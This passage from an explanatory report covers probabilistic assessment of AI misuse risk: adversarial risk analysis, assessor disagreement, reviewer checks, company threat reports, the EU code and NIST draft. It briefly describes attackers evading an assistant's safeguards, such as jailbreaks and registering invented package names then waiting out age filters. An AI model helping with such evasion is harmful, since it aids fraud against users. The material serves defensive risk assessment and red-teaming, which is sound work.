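In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended the terrorism formula as a useful first approximation. Replying to Brown and Cox, Ezell and Collins argued that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that invented examples do not show that the proposed alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

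Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but their examples do not show how often the formula misleads people in practice. They also cite Philip Tetlock's research as evidence that experts predict political events slightly worse than random guessing would, but in Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments some participants predicted such events consistently well.

Other researchers model the attacker's choice directly. In the approach Cox favoured, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least harm. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox calling such models a practical approach to antiterrorism. But the defender has to know what the attacker wants and assume that he will choose well.

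Adversarial risk analysis relaxes those assumptions. Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks set it out in their 2009 paper *Adversarial Risk Analysis*. The defender models the attacker's decision, but assigns probabilities to the attacker's aims and beliefs because the defender doesn't know them exactly. A computer then simulates many possible attackers and records what each one chooses.

For the illustrative assistant, an assessor might simulate 1,000 gangs that differ in skill, patience and access to other tools. With the current safeguards, perhaps 500 would attempt the fraud with the assistant. With stronger safeguards, perhaps 200 of those 500 would still use it, 250 would use a rival and 50 would give up. The assessor still gets probabilities to enter on the scale, but they now change with the safeguards. Their accuracy depends on the assumptions about the gangs, which are hard to check.

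This is probably the best answer for PRA for AI because it keeps the framework's bands and table. An assessor without time for a simulation can calculate the risk twice, once assuming that a blocked attacker gives up and once assuming that he moves to the next-best method. If the two results lead to different safeguards, the assessor should favour whichever works reasonably well in both cases.

### Whether opportunists adapt too

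The objection is weaker for opportunistic abuse. The shopper who discovers the chatbot's refund trick has not studied the store's defences, and if the trick stops working he will probably pay for his shopping. When many people act separately, their average behaviour can stay fairly steady even though nobody can predict what any one of them will do. A measured rate of abuse is therefore a reasonable basis for next month's estimate.

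This holds only until publicity or a repair changes the conditions. For example, a repair may push people towards a similar trick, so the old rate no longer applies.

The person who registers invented package names is more like the attackers in Brown and Cox's examples. If the assistant starts rejecting packages less than a month old, he can register names and wait five weeks. The programmers who install the package don't adapt because they don't know anything is wrong. In the package calculation, the assessor can therefore treat the error rate and the share of unchecked installations as ordinary frequencies, but should expect the share of registered names to change as attackers adapt to safeguards.

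### When assessors disagree

Assessors can reasonably choose different bands for the same pathway. In the procedure that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted from the Delphi technique, assessors make separate estimates and discuss them, but they do not have to agree fully. If well-supported estimates still differ, the framework records the highest.

Suppose three assessors put the yearly chance of the invoice fraud at 1 in 2,000, 1 in 300 and 1 in 40, which correspond to levels 2, 3 and 4. In the discussion, the third assessor learns that the company phones to confirm most large payments, and she lowers her estimate to 1 in 150. The levels are now 2, 3 and 3, so the team records level 3. The discussion corrected a factual mistake that averaging the first estimates would have hidden.

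The main argument for recording the highest estimate is that assessors tend to underestimate risk. Murphy and Matthews cite research showing that people are prone to optimism about risk. They add that teams developing AI have reasons to give low ratings, because a high rating can delay a release or require more spending. The assessor with the highest estimate may also be the only one who has noticed a particular route to harm.

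However, taking the highest rating makes the result depend on team size. Suppose each assessor has an independent 10% chance of rating a pathway one level too high, even after discussion. The chance of an inflated result is 10% with one assessor but 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, with five, because estimates that are too low cannot offset those that are too high. A system could therefore look more dangerous than its rival just because more people assessed it. The framework then takes the highest level again across each group's scenarios, so errors can raise the result a second time.

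Choosing the highest estimate is not even cautious when the assessor calculates marginal risk, because a higher estimate of the baseline, the risk without the assistant, makes the assistant look less harmful. Suppose the team agrees that the risk with the assistant is 0.003, but has baseline estimates of 0.001 and 0.002. The marginal risk is 0.001 with the higher baseline and 0.002 with the lower one.

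Murphy and Matthews would reduce disagreement earlier by replacing general impressions with 64 factors that assessors can document or measure. For the invoice fraud, for example, a team could check how often the company phones before large payments instead of debating how careful it seems. Assessors would still have to decide how much each factor matters, but they would be more likely to find out why they disagree.

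The highest estimate is a useful warning that a pathway needs more investigation. If the estimates will be used to compare systems or choose between safeguards, the team should also publish the median, the full range and the number of assessors, so that readers can tell whether all the assessors chose level 5 or only one did.

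## Checking whether a misuse model is good enough

A finished misuse model lists pathways with figures attached, and a reviewer seldom has time to repeat the assessment. Four checks will probably find the most serious faults. The reviewer checks that the model includes both targeted and opportunistic pathways, evidence for every step, an account of what would happen without the system, and a list, fixed in advance, of the events that will lead to a revision. The search for missing pathways comes first because good evidence for the other pathways cannot make up for them.

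### Both kinds of pathway

The reviewer sorts the pathways into the four combinations (planned or opportunistic, competence or limitation). If a combination has no pathways, the assessor should explain why in writing.

An assessor can fill a gap with one weak example, so the reviewer should also take ten known weaknesses of the system from complaints, test results and repair records, and check that the model includes, for each one, either a pathway that starts from it or a reason why nobody could profit from it. If four of the ten have neither, the assessor has to search again. With a sample of only ten, the share missing overall could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the reviewer can't tell how big the gap is.

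Wisakanto and colleagues call risks hidden by a blind spot in the assessment method "unknown knowns". People often discover these risks only after release. A reviewer who chooses the weaknesses independently is more likely to find these risks earlier.

### Evidence for every step

Each step should name the evidence behind its figure. An assessor's judgement is acceptable if the model labels it as judgement. For the invoice fraud against the illustrative assistant's invented company, the record might look like this:

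| Step | Figure | Evidence named | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gang tries within a year | 0.5 | The assessor's judgement | Do banks or police have figures for similar frauds? |
| The safeguards fail | 0.3 | A red-team test | Did the testers have as much time as the gang would? |
| The gang completes all four stages | 0.02 | A trial of the writing stage, and judgement for the rest | Which stages has nobody measured? |

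The reviewer should spend the most time on figures that could change the risk level. If the gang were certain to try, the yearly risk would double from 0.003 to 0.006, but the pathway would stay at level 3. The 0.02, however, is based on only a 10% chance that the gang receives the money before anyone phones to check. If that chance were 50%, the 0.02 would become 0.1, the yearly risk would be 0.015, and the pathway would move to level 4. So the most important missing evidence is about how companies approve payments, which no test of the assistant would supply.

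For red-team tests, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends comparing the testers' skills, time and resources with those of a real attacker, and making the task easier if the testers are at a disadvantage. When testers attempt a harmless substitute for the real task, the substitute should be at least as easy as causing the harm, because otherwise their failure might only show that the substitute was too hard.

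Wisakanto and colleagues also want assessors to write down their assumptions, because one failed assumption can invalidate a whole assessment. In the invoice fraud, for example, the assessor assumes that a gang stopped by the safeguards gives up.

### The comparison without the system

A statement such as "the marginal risk is low" is incomplete without the names of the tools the attacker would otherwise use. The reviewer should also look for the date of the comparison and a reason to think this attacker could get each tool.

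The date matters because a baseline can change while the system stays the same. With a rival assistant as the baseline, the illustrative assistant added 0.0005 to the yearly risk of the invoice fraud. If the rival's developer then blocked such frauds, the gang's best alternative would be to work without AI, where the yearly risk is 0.001. The illustrative assistant would then add 0.002, four times as much as before.

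Stelling and colleagues found this kind of comparison in the safety policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which let the companies judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if someone else developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. A reviewer should therefore ask for the total risk as well as the marginal risk.

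### Events that force a revision

An assessor who decides after an incident whether it matters can always find a reason to leave the model alone. The events that force a revision should be in writing before release, with numbers where possible. For the illustrative assistant, they might be:

| Event | What the assessor revises |
|---|---|
| The assistant gains a new tool, such as access to a payment system | The list of pathways |
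| The safeguards fail in more than 40% of a quarterly red-team test | Every pathway that relies on those safeguards |
| More than 0.2% of answers contain an invented package name | The yearly loss from invented packages |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak that works on the assistant | The number of attempts and the chance that safeguards fail |
| Somebody misuses the assistant in a way that is not on the list | The search that should have found it |
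| Six months pass without any of these events | All baselines and any figure based on judgement |

Stelling and colleagues found fixed evaluation schedules in some developers' policies. Naver promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, and Anthropic's 2025 policy set limits based on both time and computing used. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for how often they committed to evaluate. Ten scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more capable. A reviewer should check in particular whether such outside changes trigger a new evaluation, because a schedule tied only to new versions of the model would miss a jailbreak published between releases.

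### Comparing the model with observed misuse

After release, the reviewer can compare the model's predictions with what people do, and for a frequent abuse the count alone is informative. The model predicts 600 harmful installations of invented packages a year. If the developer's monitoring detects one in ten, it should find about 60. Chance alone would rarely bring that below 45, so a count of 25 would suggest that the model's prediction is too high or that monitoring detects a smaller share of cases than the developer believes.

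Even a count of 60 would not show that every part of the model is right. If the assistant invents names half as often as predicted but attackers register twice the predicted share of them, the total stays the same. The reviewer should check each quantity separately where possible. The developer can count invented names in its own logs and look up how many of them appear in the public registries.

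Counting losses is almost useless for checking the estimated risk of the invoice fraud, because a year without a loss is very likely even if the estimate is much too low. If the yearly risk is 0.003, as estimated, the chance of no loss in the first year is 99.7%. If the assessor has underestimated the risk tenfold, the chance is still 97%.

Earlier steps happen more often and are easier to check. Suppose investigators find 20 attempts by different gangs to use the assistant for payment fraud, and the safeguards failed in 12 of them. The model gave each attempt a 0.3 chance of getting past the safeguards, which predicts six failures. If that figure were right, 12 or more failures would occur in only about one in 200 such samples, so the assessor should raise the figure. The true failure rate may be even higher than the observed 60%, because the 20 attempts exclude any that got past the safeguards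 unnoticed.

Before release there are no such data, but there may be data on older systems. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers record how past risk predictions compared with the actual effects of similar models. A reviewer could ask for this record and check whether the same assessors repeatedly overestimated or underestimated the risk.

### Company threat reports as a check

AI companies publish accounts of misuse they have detected and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fall into seven areas, including cyber operations, surveillance, and scams and fraud.

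The most reliable way to use such a report is to check it for pathways missing from the model. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* reports that two linked Iranian units with 16 Claude accounts claimed to have surveilled or profiled 6,388 Iranians over a year. The illustrative assistant can browse the web and write code, but its pathways include nothing like this. The reviewer should send the list back and ask for a surveillance pathway, since one real case is enough to show that the pathway is possible.

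The list also lacks influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion or politics. OpenAI described five of them in three reports from 2026:

- In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covered two groups of accounts. One wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices.
- In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covered a supposed expert community with copied academic work on its website. The operation was elaborate but seems to have reached relatively few people.
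- In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered a fake think tank run from Russia and a set of invented journalists run from Iran.

All five cases in these three reports were planned campaigns, but a reviewer cannot infer from this how common such campaigns are. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A routine scam had little chance of being included.

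Selective detection and publication can strongly distort the picture of misuse. Suppose a company has 10,000 cases of misuse, 100 sophisticated and 9,900 routine. It detects half of the sophisticated cases and publishes a fifth of those it detects. It detects a fifth of the routine cases and publishes one in a thousand of those.

- Sophisticated: 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 published cases
- Routine: 9,900 × 0.2 × 0.001 ≈ 2 published cases

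About 83% of the published cases are sophisticated, compared with 1% of all cases. A reader who knew that sophisticated cases were 500 times as likely to be published as routine ones could correct for this. But if they were only 50 times as likely, the same ten sophisticated and two routine published cases would mean that about 9% of all misuse was sophisticated. Nobody can calculate the true share from the reports without knowing the company's detection and publication rates.

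This bias mostly hides opportunistic abuse. The tenant who gets his landlord's address from an assistant is unlikely to appear in a threat report, even if thousands of people do the same. A model that consists mostly of state-backed campaigns may match the published cases well and still omit most of the misuse that the system's users encounter. To estimate how much misuse is routine, the reviewer should ask the developer for a random sample of detected cases, sorted by the four combinations, and an estimate of how many cases the developer fails to detect.

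The reports are also weak evidence of how much harm occurred. In the Russian operation from October, the operators' internal reports claimed successes that OpenAI could not always confirm. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for. But OpenAI did find evidence that the campaign prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. A reviewer should judge severity by confirmed effects like this and leave out the operators' claims.

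Intentions can also be unclear. Anthropic's report includes five biology cases involving working scientists, and the company said it could not assert that they meant harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. These cases may not count as misuse under Anderljung and Hazell's definition, so the reviewer should keep them separate from confirmed cases.

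Only one of Anthropic's cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. It was a case of illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The lack of other cases could mean that these models' safeguards work well, that fewer people had access to them, or that misusers hid better, so it is not enough evidence to lower the estimates for a new model.

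### What the EU code and the NIST draft require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Its safety rules are in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (10 July 2025). They apply only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which in the Act means large-scale risk specific to a model's most powerful capabilities. They do not apply to AI systems built on those models, so they would not cover a company that builds an assistant on somebody else's model.

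Companies that sign the code commit to identifying systemic risks through a structured process and developing scenarios for each one. They then analyse each risk in five ways, which may overlap and which they may have to repeat:

1. They gather information that does not depend on the model.
2. They evaluate the model.
3. They model how the risk could lead to harm.
4. They estimate the risk.
5. They monitor the model after release.

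The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that modelling should inform the design of evaluations, monitoring should feed back into the analysis, and estimates should cover both likelihood and severity. The chapter itself says companies will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A reviewer could cite that provision to question a model that consists of a few paragraphs of expert opinion.

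NIST AI 800-1 is voluntary guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was set up at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current version is the second public draft, released in January 2025 after more than 70 experts commented on the first, according to NIST. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the end of the second consultation, on 15 March 2025, but no final version. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), updated in March 2026, still calls the guidance a draft.

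The draft is closer to the reviewer's four tests than the EU code is, because it deals specifically with misuse. Under the draft, developers list "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile names the attacker, the chain of tasks leading to harm, how the model's capabilities help with each task, and the harm itself. For every profile, developers estimate likelihood and impact, and compare the model with tools that attackers already have. They also plan how to add new profiles and what to do if later measurements show that their safeguards are inadequate.

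Neither the code's commitments on scenarios and risk analysis nor NIST's threat profiles require developers to model competences and limitations separately. Both texts concentrate on powerful capabilities. The NIST draft covers models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It also describes safeguards as often brittle and recommends red-teaming them, but its threat profiles have no entry for an error that a misuser could exploit, such as an invented package name. A developer could therefore follow the draft carefully and still fail the reviewer's first test. Adding a line to each profile for the limitation the attacker exploits would largely solve this.

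### How developers' risk modelling scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published their evaluation of twelve companies' safety policies in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. The revised version still assesses Anthropic's May 2025 policy rather than the February 2026 rewrite, and it predates Meta's new framework from April 2026.

Risk modelling accounts for 10% of a company's overall score. The researchers divided it into three parts:

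- *Published models* (40%): the company has a risk model for every kind of risk it identifies, and publishes it without dangerous details.
- *Method* (40%): the company defines a precise method, such as event trees or fault trees, uses red-team findings, and gives priority to the most severe and probable risks.
- *Outside review* (20%): independent experts check the models and are accountable for their opinions.

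For each criterion, 0% means the policy does not mention it, 50% means moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard.

| Company | Published models | Method | Outside review | Risk modelling overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| xAI | 50% | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 21% | 50% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 9% | 25% | 18% |
| G42 | 10% | 2% | 50% | 15% |
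| Nvidia | 25% | 9% | 0% | 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 9% | 0% | 13% |
| Amazon | 10% | 4% | 25% | 11% |
| Cohere | 10% | 11% | 0% | 9% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The median score is about 14%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 49%, so even the best current practices combined fall well short of what the researchers expect. Outsiders could not compare predictions with later events because no company published probability or severity scores for its risk models.

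xAI's first two scores differ because the company published the steps by which somebody might design a biological or chemical weapon but said almost nothing about how it arrived at them. A reviewer could find such a pathway plausible without being able to tell what xAI had left out.

These scores measure what companies promise in their policies. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do better work than it publishes, or fail to keep its promises, and that other evaluators might score the same passage differently. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's policy. A high score is therefore no reason to skip the four tests. The risk-modelling criteria also do not cover opportunistic abuse, so a company could score 100% without modelling it.

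### How far PRA for AI has been tested

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) describe the PRA for AI workbook as an alpha version in initial user testing, and report favourable comments from experts. This is some evidence that people can use the framework and that specialists find it sensible. It does not show that people find more pathways with the framework than with other methods, or that two teams using it would reach similar risk levels.

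Researchers could test coverage on an older AI system. Several teams would list its misuse pathways using only information from before its release, some with the workbook and some without it, in the same number of hours. Researchers would then check the lists against later incidents. The teams without the workbook are essential, because if they find 19 of 30 incidents and the teams with it find 20, the workbook has added little. The researchers should also score planned and opportunistic misuse separately, and include complaints and support records.

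Agreement between assessors is easier to measure. Suppose two assessors independently decide whether each of 50 pathways belongs at risk level 4 or above. Both say yes to 10 and no to 30, and they disagree on the other 10, with each saying yes to five of those. They agree on 80% of the pathways. But each of them said yes 30% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance:

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58

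A common measure, Cohen's kappa, shows how much of the remaining possible agreement they achieved:

(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The assessors achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is much less reassuring than 80%. Even high agreement would not prove them right, because assessors who start from the same supplied examples may make the same mistakes.

A reviewer can run a small version of this check on any finished model. The reviewer asks a second assessor to rate ten of the pathways using the same evidence, without seeing the original ratings. If the two sets of ratings often differ by more than one level, the reviewer should not rely on the model to choose between safeguards until the assessors have found out why.
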